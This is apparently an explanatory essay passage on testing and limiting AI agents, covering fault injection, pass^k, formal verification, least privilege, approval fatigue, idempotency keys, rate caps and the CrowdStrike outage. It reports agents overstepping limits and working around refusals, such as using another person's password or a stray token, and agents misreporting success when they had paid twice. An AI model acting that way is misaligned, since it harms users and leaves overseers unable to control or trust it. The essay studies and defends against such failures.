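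Tests can have ordinary defects too. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, on which the agents' measured accuracy was much higher.

A simulation also reflects its developers' beliefs about the real service. If the shop's programmers wrongly think the bank rejects duplicate payments, their simulated bank will reject them, and an agent that pays twice will pass the test. The Ariane 5 project had a similar weakness when it used a software model instead of the real measuring units.

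Changing the simulation between runs helps a little. Rabanser and colleagues renamed data fields, wrapped replies in an extra layer and rewrote times such as "14:00:00" as "2:00 PM". Most models did nearly as well as before. Conventional code that expects one exact format would often fail after such a change, so language models have an advantage here, although the harness around them may still break.

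### Fault injection

Rabanser and colleagues also injected faults into tool calls. They measured robustness as the success rate with faults divided by the success rate without them, capped at 1. Most models scored near 1.

Few of these faults reached the agent, so the result is less reassuring than it looks next to the Cornell experiment, in which agents behaved unsafely in 65% of runs with an error. The published procedure selects 20% of calls for a fault, then retries each of them up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%, of calls end in a failure that the agent has to deal with. In the Cornell experiment, a missing file stayed missing, so the agent had to deal with it.

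The choice of faults also made the test easier. Nine in ten were explicit errors, such as a timeout or a refused connection. Only one in ten was a partial, malformed or empty reply, although Kaynar and colleagues found that partial data misled agents far more often than a refusal did. The score also depends only on whether the task succeeded, so an agent that gets past a refused login by using somebody else's password counts as robust.

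A useful fault test has to record the steps an agent took to reach its result. Pan and colleagues recommend checking whether the agent respected its permissions, used valid information and stopped when it should have. They also cite experiments with AgentChaos, a tool that injects faults into an agent's web traffic. In those experiments, reliability depended on the software around the model, called the harness, as well as on the model. A company that builds its own harness therefore cannot rely on fault tests that the model's developer ran with a different one.

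Fault injection reveals poor handling only of the faults that testers thought to inject. It does not measure how often any fault will occur in real use.

### Why one success says little

The next step is to run whole tasks several times each, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time on the same request. Rabanser and colleagues set models to always choose the most probable next word where they could. The results still varied, partly because of small rounding differences that depend on how busy the provider's computers are.

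Suppose that each run of a task has an independent 90% chance of success. The chance that eight runs all succeed is then 0.9⁸, or 43%. A tester who runs the task once will probably see it succeed but learn very little, since an agent that fails half the time would also pass a single test half the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success rules out only success rates below 5%, and eight successes in a row rule out only rates below about 69%.

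Researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways. The pass@k measure counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 99.6% on pass@8 and 0.4% on pass^8. Pass@k suits a programmer who can choose the best of eight drafts, but pass^k is more relevant for an agent that pays refunds without review, because every run has consequences.

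An average success rate also hides where the failures fall. Another agent might reach 90% by always succeeding on nine tasks in ten and always failing on the tenth. This agent is easier to manage, because its developer can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person. Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. With five runs, a task contributes 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so C is useful only alongside the success rate.

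### Capability and reliability

Consistency is one of the study's four dimensions of reliability, which together have twelve measures. The Princeton University researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Besides τ-bench, they used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files. They ran every task five times and generated five rewordings of each instruction.

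| Dimension | Question | Measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs go the same way? | Outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, cost | Outcomes still vary in all models; the order of actions varies more than the kinds |
| Robustness | Does the agent cope with changed conditions? | Tool faults, changed formats, reworded instructions | High for faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
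| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Better calibration, mixed results on discrimination |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds the most common |

A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is the agent's ability to give higher confidence to tasks it gets right than to tasks it gets wrong. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome.

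Over two years of releases, the models became substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their behavior varies more. It may also be partly because a small model that fails a hard task every time counts as perfectly consistent.

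The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has its own formula:

S = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation)

Rabanser and colleagues score severity as 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for the worst. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of tasks and empties a live database in the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99, and averaging that with its other scores would make it look better still. They therefore leave safety out of the average and do not let good scores elsewhere offset any drop in it.

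That decision is right but doesn't go far enough, because S is itself an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks also scores 0.99. A company choosing between these two agents would have to look at the individual violations.

The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is plausible, but the size of the gap depends a lot on the chosen measures. Most models were already near the maximum for faults and formats, so that part of the overall score had little room to rise. The consistency score can also fall when an agent improves. If an agent that always failed a task now succeeds in four runs out of five, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, though most users would prefer the new agent. A measure such as pass^5, which counts only success in all five runs, would have avoided this problem.

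The study also used only one harness for each test and relied on an older model, GPT-4o, to judge violations. It does not cover the stronger models released since May 2026, some of which may have narrowed the gap. Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability guarantees reliability only in a model that never fails, and that two models with the same accuracy can still differ greatly in how they fail.

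### Trials without real actions

The most realistic test short of release is shadow mode, which gives the agent real requests and logs the actions it proposes without carrying them out. The shop could run its refund agent alongside its staff for a month and compare the agent's decisions with theirs.

A trial on real requests, with the agent's actions blocked, exposes the agent to cases that a test designer would not invent, such as a customer who writes in two languages about an order that predates the current database. It can also reveal wrong settings. If the harness logs the address each command would have gone to, a reviewer can see that a command to delete test data was directed at the live database.

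This kind of trial does not carry out the agent's proposed actions, which limits what it can test. An agent that requests a deletion needs a reply before it can continue, so the harness must either supply a made-up one or stop. The trial can therefore test a single refund decision quite well, but not a long task in which each step depends on the last. It also cannot show that a retry would have paid a customer twice or overloaded the bank's service. When the agent and the staff disagree, somebody has to find out who was right.

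A live trial on a few customers removes most of these limits, at the price of exposing those customers to the remaining defects.

### What clean tests can prove

Suppose that an agent passes every test. If its true chance of failure is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%, and for large n it is very close to

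p = 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million tasks.

One failure in the n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer then fixes the defect, the fix creates a new version, and strictly speaking the count of runs starts again.

Cruise estimated that the collision defect in its driverless cars could cause serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic, Cruise would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such injury.

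For agents that work only on computers, meeting the conditions under which the formula holds can be much harder than doing enough runs. If a run costs ten cents, 3 million runs cost $300,000, which a large company can afford, and if none of them fails, the bound on the failure rate drops to one in a million.

One condition is that the runs are independent. If the shop runs 30 tasks 100 times each, it has 3,000 runs but has tested only 30 tasks. An agent that fails every time on certain kinds of request could still fail on nearly 10% of the requests that real customers send.

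The tests must also resemble real use, which is difficult to achieve for agents. In classical reliability engineering, a failure rate applies to a known mix of demands on a system. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, so testers have no fixed mix to sample fairly. They also note that "failure" is hard to define when an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route.

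Test results are also reliable only if someone notices every failure and the system stays the same after the test. Some failures are silent, and every update to the model, the harness or an outside service changes the system.

The formula applies especially poorly to dormant defects, such as the one in Knight Capital's Power Peg function, because clean runs while a defect is dormant don't show what will happen once something activates it.

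### One failure in a billion hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration has a much stricter target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would need about 34 years.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish the very low failure rates required of such software in a practical amount of time. They also rejected two proposed shortcuts. Models that extrapolate from the rate at which testers find bugs still need far too much testing. Combining several separately written programs could in theory reach the target if the programs failed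 independently, but showing independence at such low rates would also take an impractical amount of testing. Experiments in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs support this second objection.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose that an engineer starts with no particular view of the failure rate and sees a program run for t hours without failing. Under a simple statistical model, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

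t / (t + s)

A program that has run for some period without failing, such as a year, has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. To be confident of a billion hours without failure after a few thousand hours of testing, an engineer would have to be nearly confident already, for reasons other than the test.

Aviation relies on standards that require predictable behaviour, stated operating conditions and extensive checks during development. These requirements can justify considerable trust in the software, but they do not measure its failure rate, and a false assumption can get through all of them, as one did with the 737 MAX.

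Greater computing power has weakened one part of the 1993 argument. A developer could in principle run a million copies of an agent in simulation and collect 3 billion hours in about four months. But any errors in the simulation would affect all of those hours, so they would not amount to 3 billion hours of evidence about the real world.

Most agents do not need to meet aviation's target. An agent that drafts replies for a person to approve can be useful even if it fails on one task in ten, though Rabanser and colleagues consider that rate unacceptable for an agent that works unattended. If a refund agent can never pay more than $50 at a time or $1,000 a day, a few thousand test runs without a failure may be enough, because the company can bear the failures that the tests have not ruled out.

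### Claims that hold only under stated conditions

Pan and colleagues propose a general programme for making such modest claims, in which any claim about reliability must come with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. For the shop, a failure might be any refund that goes to the wrong customer or exceeds the amount paid. The conditions would include the languages customers may use and the versions of the model, harness and payment service. Without these details, a claim that the agent is "99.9% reliable" has no clear meaning.

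The developer first lists the ways the system could fail, with the causes, warning signs and controls for each. Engineers call this failure mode and effects analysis. The developer uses this list to plan the tests. After release, the developer records each failure and how much the system has been used, and checks whether each repair made failures less frequent.

Ordinary tests rarely reach the worst conditions, so Pan and colleagues also recommend accelerated testing, which manufacturers have long used on physical parts. A tester can run more tasks than real users would, use harder or damaged inputs, or worsen the environment, for example by making several tools fail at once. This finds weaknesses faster, but it does not give the failure rate in normal use unless the tester knows how often such conditions normally occur.

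The programme's most demanding rule requires developers to record every change to a prompt, model, tool, permission policy or workflow and retest whatever it affects, because earlier test results may no longer hold. Many companies change their prompts often, so the rule is practical only if most of the tests run automatically. But it addresses a real cause of harm, as Waymo's school-bus defect showed.

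The programme is based on long experience with other machines, not on evidence that it makes agents fail less. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that current studies of agents use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers created, and that these studies cannot yet be used to estimate how often agents fail in the field. Nobody has published a large record of agent failures that also shows how much the agents were used. Until such a record exists, Pan and colleagues regard practices such as limiting an agent's actions as sound engineering whose effect no one has measured.

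### Proof instead of sampling

A test shows what a program did on the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification uses mathematics to show what a program will do on every input. It requires a specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do, and a mathematical description of the program and the machine it runs on. The proof derives the specification from the description step by step.

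Suppose the shop's harness has a function that determines whether a deletion may go ahead, and it is specified to return "yes" only for addresses on an approved list. A tester can try thousands of addresses, but a proof that the function meets its specification covers every possible address, including those with strange characters or a million letters.

Language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs because a program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. People have to trust only the checker, a small program they can examine closely.

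Until recently the main obstacle to formal verification was labour. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4, a famous success, took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that a model could do most of this kind of work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

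The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. For each library, the project has small test programs that feed generated inputs to particular functions. Claude's proofs cover all inputs up to a fixed size, not just a sample. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

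This result is stronger than many earlier proofs for two reasons. First, the proofs apply to the compiled code that the processor runs, so the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, could not introduce errors afterwards. Second, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and it had to fix some of them before the proof would work.

The proofs do not show that the libraries give correct answers. An image library that turned every photograph black could still be proved never to crash. The proofs cover only 239 test entry points, not every way a program might use the libraries. They also assume a particular model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The test programs do only one thing at a time, so the proofs do not cover race conditions between operations running at the same time.

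### Wrong specifications and missing models

Other tools are better suited to race conditions. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) describes TLA+, a language for describing a system's possible sequences of states and a rule they must follow, such as "at most one traffic light is ever green". A program can then search those sequences for one that breaks the rule. AWS's outage of October 2025 began with a race condition. Checking a TLA+ description of AWS's Enactor programs against the rule that no Enactor may delete the plan in use would probably have exposed the sequence of events that led to the outage, provided the description allowed for one Enactor being very slow.

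This method already finds bugs in software for agents. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude to write formal-language descriptions of Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but they caution that such a run does not show that the code is correct. A checked proof applies only to its own specification and description of the system. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove.

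The specification itself can be dangerous, as it was for Ariane 5's inertial reference units and for MCAS. Someone could validly prove that the shop's harness deletes records only at the address listed under "test database", but if that address belonged to the live database, the agent would still delete 40,000 customer records.

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how agents write proofs for the company's encryption library and ordinary software checks them, so people can spend their time reviewing the specification. This works well for encryption because published standards define the right answer in detail. Nobody has a comparable definition of the right response to an angry customer, so there is no prospect of proving that a language model will always choose it.

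A proof also doesn't cover outside systems that are not part of the description. The shop could prove that its harness sends the bank at most one payment request per order, but not that the bank will pay only once. The shop can add an assumption about how the bank behaves, but any proof that the bank pays only once would then depend on that assumption.

The software that a proved program runs on can still contain defects. *log who watches the watchers* describes running a fuzzer on a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and finding a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used to write the library and prove it correct. The proof had assumed that the runtime, the supporting code a program needs while it runs, was correct. Fuzzing remains useful after a proof because it also exercises the code that the proof didn't cover.

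For agents, the most promising use of proof is probably to verify a small program that sits between the model and the outside world. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "verified wrapper" and give the example of a rule against deleting files outside the working directory. A developer can state such a rule exactly and prove that the wrapper enforces it. The proof holds whatever the model writes, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the files.

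## Limiting what a wrong action can do

Testing and proof leave some defects undiscovered, so developers also limit the damage a wrong action can do. In the online shop, an agent asked to empty the test database sent the deletion to the live one because a settings file gave the wrong address. Several protections could have stopped the command or made the data recoverable. Any of them can fail, so the shop needs more than one, and they should not all rely on the same settings file.

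| Protection | What happens to the deletion | How the protection can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials limited to the task | The password opens only the test database, so the live one refuses | Somebody copied the live password along with the address |
| Separate accounts for test and live systems | Nothing in the test account can reach the live database | The agent finds a live password in another file |
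| Preview of effects | The database reports 40,000 rows, the newest two minutes old | The preview just repeats the label "test" from the settings file |
| Independent rule | A separate program refuses to delete more than 100 rows | The agent deletes 100 rows at a time |
| Human approval | An employee notices the row count and refuses | The employee has approved 50 harmless requests that day |
| Delayed deletion | The database hides the rows and erases them a week later | Nobody notices within the week |
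| Backup under another credential | The shop restores last night's copy | The backups stopped working months ago |

### Credentials limited to the task

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions that its current task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it at several levels, including which tools an agent has, what it may do with each one, and how much data it gets back. For example, the shop's agent needs a deletion tool, but only for one table in one database.

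It is hard to limit the permissions of agents that do many kinds of work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that permissions broad enough for every task will often be too broad for any particular one. It adds that agents often choose a tool with more privileges than they need.

One solution is to give an agent only the permissions its current task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on invented office tasks, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed. Compared with giving the agent all 15, limits based on the employee's department reduced permissions, weighted by risk, by 27.9%. Adding a small language model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

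The model also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks. Noyan had beforehand set a limit of less than 10% for a usable system. The 84.4% includes permissions the model wrongly removed, and no agent carried out the tasks, so the experiment does not show how much harm the limits would prevent.

Wrong refusals can also cause trouble, because agents often look for a way around a refusal, as the Cornell experiment showed. Narrow credentials therefore protect the live database only if the agent cannot find broader ones. The PocketOS agent, for example, found its token in a file unrelated to its task.

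### Previews and staged changes

Many harnesses check the text of a command before running it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that such checks often fail. For example, if a harness blocks the usual deletion command, an agent can delete the same file with a line of Python.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that controls the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can restore an earlier state.

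YoloFS was tested on 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as one that tidies code, secretly deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the remaining three, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS left the success rate about the same (99% compared with 98%) and cut the average number of interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4.

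The three missed cases show how an accurate preview can still fail. In one, an installation script overwrote the project's settings with those for a live system, and the agent judged the new settings "safe and expected", as a person in a hurry might well have done.

Holding back file changes does not help once an agent has sent a message or read a secret. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to outgoing actions, which wait in an outbox while a program checks the whole task. In tests, the system stopped all 45 risky workflows before any harmful effect, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. Agents using it completed ordinary tasks about as well as before. However, as in shadow mode, an agent that needs a reply before its next step cannot continue.

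### A rule that the agent cannot waive

Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting the agent's authority like that of an untrusted service account. Permissions and independent checks then have to enforce the agent's instructions. The Therac-25's checks were not independent in this way because its designers had replaced some hardware interlocks with software.

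A fixed rule, such as a limit on how many rows can be deleted, is easy to test but does not distinguish legitimate deletions from wrong ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a more flexible check, a second model that classifies proposed actions as safe or dangerous. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved.

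The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, does not clearly permit erasing its history.

Blocking a bad action does not complete the task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) tested two small models on simulated airline and shop requests. Their checks stopped up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. Stronger models probably recover better, and Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds a safer route after a refusal.

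### The case against frequent approval

When a person must approve each action, the agent stops until somebody answers, so a job left running overnight may wait until morning. People also start approving requests by habit, and some turn them off. In 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user had let the agent act without asking.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most direct evidence of habitual approval. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

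The testers were working on practice projects, and people protecting their own company's data would probably be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt less. But research from outside the company found similar behavior. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers described clicking through familiar requests, especially under time pressure.

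Results from OpenHands, which asks before continuing, give some support to requiring approval. Qu and colleagues found that it overstepped less often than three more permissive products and completed slightly more tasks (74.8%, compared with 69.9% to 73.5%). The comparison is not conclusive, because the products differ in other ways and Qu and colleagues excluded OpenHands runs that timed out.

A better approach is to ask users for approval less often, and about decisions that deserve their attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a whole plan instead of one for each step. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users presumably reject plans because they consider them poor, not dangerous, but they are at least reading the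 plans. The agent may still depart from an approved plan, so plan approval works best with a technical limit on the agent's actions.

*Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that a permission request should show whether the action can be undone. The shop could let its agent make reversible changes freely and require approval only for permanent deletions in the live database. An employee who gets one request a month is more likely to read it than someone who gets 50 a day. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

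### Which actions can be undone

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) divides the effects of an agent's actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. A compensatable effect is one that another action can make up for, usually at some cost.

| Kind of action | Examples | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hiding database rows, editing a file with a saved earlier version | Let the agent proceed and keep a record |
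| Costly to reverse | Paying a refund, booking a courier | Limit the amount and prepare a way to compensate |
| Irreversible | Sending an e-mail, revealing a password, erasing the only copy of a file | Delay the action or ask a person |

An e-mail can't be undone once it arrives, because the recipient's provider has a copy and the recipient may act on it before reading a correction. A payment can be recovered only if the recipient still has the money and either the recipient or the bank cooperates. If the agent writes a wrong value to someone else's system, other programs may use it before the agent can restore the old one.

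Whether an action can be reversed often depends on how the system is set up. An e-mail held in an outbox for ten minutes can be cancelled during that time. If a database hides deleted rows for a week before erasing them, the deletion can be undone within that week, provided that the agent cannot erase the rows immediately by another route.

A backup helps when nobody notices a wrong action in time. The shop should store it under an account whose password the agent never has, so that the agent can't erase both the data and the backup. PocketOS lost the backups on its storage volume together with the data. The shop should also practise restoring the backup, since backups can fail silently, as they did for 60 days on the computer that ran Wu's personal assistant.

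No published experiment seems to have measured how much delaying deletions or keeping separate backups reduces the harm agents do, but the incidents are a good reason to use both. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files, the loss was permanent. People may be more likely to report permanent losses, so the share among all such accidents could be lower.

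### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a unique label that stops a service from carrying out the same request twice. Suppose the shop's agent refunds an order. The harness creates a key, saves it and attaches it to the payment request. The bank makes the payment and records the key with the result. If the reply gets lost, the harness sends the request again with the same key, and the bank returns the recorded result without paying again.

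A harness can also calculate the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) derives it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period. But if a retry falls in the next period, the key changes and the bank may pay twice. If a customer is owed two equal refunds in the same period, both may get the same key, and the bank would pay only one. A random key, saved once for each intended payment, avoids both problems.

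*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) shows that checking whether the first request worked before sending it again does not always prevent a duplicate. When a payment request times out, it may have been lost or may still be on its way, and the agent's check finds no payment in either case. Sending the request again completes the task if the first one was lost, but pays twice if it was only delayed. Waiting before the check solves the problem only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

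Li tested this with nine models and six simulated services. When only the reply had been lost, the strongest models checked first and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Making every service accept keys reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% of runs. The agents reported success in 90% of the runs with duplicates, so their reports would not have revealed the problem.

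Keys help only where the service supports them. In *UndoBench*, retrying after a lost reply produced duplicates in 53% of trials, and attaching keys reduced this only to 45%. Only three of the 12 simulated tasks used a service that recognised keys, and those three had no duplicates. The models tested were small, but a better model could not have made the other services recognise keys.

The harness should manage the keys, because a model may choose the wrong one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave the model GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an irrelevant one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the irrelevant key was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the irrelevant key was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models made the right choice every time.

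A key prevents only repetition. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the key ensures that it does so once.

### Transactions and compensating actions

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Until the program commits the transaction, the database can restore the old values. This lets the shop's harness preview a deletion reliably. It can delete the rows inside a transaction, count them, and commit only if the number is plausible.

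No single transaction normally covers a shop, a bank and a courier. Programs instead use compensating actions, a method called a saga. If the agent charges a customer, reserves the last item in stock and then fails to book a courier, the program releases the item and then refunds the customer. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) does this from a log of completed actions, without relying on the model to work out how to recover.

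A compensating action, such as refunding a mistaken charge, may not reverse every effect of the original action. The customer may have paid an overdraft fee before the refund arrived. The refund can also fail, and the log may not show whether there was a charge to refund. In *UndoBench*, a recovery method that kept its own log but could not query the service still produced duplicates in 52% of trials, almost as often as simple retrying.

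Recovery is easier when the agent's work consists of files that its owner controls. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return its files and conversation to an earlier point, with a note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this gave a higher success rate than carrying on, starting again or having a safety model review each action. With GPT-5.4, the safety review did markedly worse than carrying on, while with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini it did about the same. The experiment measured completed tasks, not prevented harm, and AgentRewind cannot undo network requests.

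### Rate caps and circuit breakers

A rate cap limits how much an agent can do in a given time. A circuit breaker, which can cut off calls to a failing service, can also stop an agent after too many errors or too much spending. Suppose the shop normally refunds about $600 a day. It could use these rules:

```
Limits: $50 per refund, $1,000 per day,
        3 errors in a row, 20 errors per day

Before each refund:
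    if the breaker is open or amount > 50: refuse
    if spent_today + amount > 1000: open the breaker and refuse
    spent_today = spent_today + amount

After each refund:
    if the bank confirms it: errors_in_a_row = 0
    otherwise: add 1 to errors_in_a_row and to errors_today
    if errors_in_a_row = 3 or errors_today = 20: open the breaker

When the breaker opens: alert a person, who alone can close it
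```

The program adds each payment to the day's total before sending the request, because a payment may go through even if the reply never arrives. All copies of the agent must share one total, or 20 copies could spend $20,000 a day. The program must also check and update the total in a single step. If two copies both read $960 and each then pays $40, the total reaches $1,040.

The error limits match the limits on blocks in Anthropic's Claude Code, which stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. They are a reasonable starting point, but Anthropic gives no evidence that they are the best limits.

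Spending and error limits catch different defects. If the agent refunds the wrong customers, the bank confirms every payment and the error count stays at zero, but the spending limit still caps the loss. Neither limit would have saved the shop's customer table, which the agent emptied with one successful command. To limit deletions, the program has to count the rows deleted, because a single command can delete a whole table.

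A cap set too low stops legitimate work, perhaps on the busiest day of the year, while a cap set too high allows a large loss. A defect that wastes $100 a day may never trigger either limit. Stopping the system must also be safe, which it is for refunds but not always for driverless cars.

### What outside services can do

Only the owner of an outside service can add some of these protections. In Li's experiment, when checking could not reveal what had happened, the design of the service accounted for 81% of the explained variation in duplicates, and the choice of model accounted for 8%. Changing the harness made almost no difference.

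Payment, e-mail and cloud companies could probably help most by accepting an idempotency key on every request that changes something and storing it until after any likely retry. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes tools that require keys and store them for 24 hours by default, so a retry two days later could still repeat the action.

Services can also offer credentials limited to particular operations and systems, and make narrow credentials the easiest to create. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for cloud platforms to provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. Without such options, even a careful customer has to give an agent more access than its task requires.

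A deletion delay should apply to requests from software as well as to clicks on a website. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway's delay applied only to website clicks. Delays use extra storage, and a customer sometimes needs to erase leaked personal data at once. The service could allow immediate deletion with a second credential that the customer keeps away from its agents.

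## Releasing changes in stages

A staged rollout limits how many users or machines a new defect can reach, while permissions and spending caps limit what an agent can do in one task. A company releases a change to a small group first and expands the release only if its measurements stay good. In July 2024, an update released without these stages crashed millions of computers in little more than an hour.

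### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches for attacks on a company's computers. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where one error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out data files describing new attack techniques, but it did not release these in stages because they had to arrive quickly to be useful.

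CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a miscount. In February 2024 the company released code for a new kind of attack description. The definition listed 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. At first this did no harm, because every description had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases used the same wildcard, and so did the four descriptions it released in March and April.

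On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more descriptions, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. A checking program approved it because that program was also written for 21 values. Falcon then tried to read the missing 21st value, past the end of its list, and crashed Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. Many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

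According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. Crashed machines needed a working connection to fetch the corrected file, and many crashed again before they could. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told customers to start these machines in a recovery mode, find the faulty file and delete it. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need a recovery key. The company introduced automated repairs three days later, and about 99% of the machines running Falcon were back online after ten days.

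A trial on a few hundred machines would very probably have exposed the problem, because a machine crashed the next time Falcon applied the new description. A test with a specific value in the last field would also have exposed it. CrowdStrike has since added such tests, a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list, and staged release for the data files.

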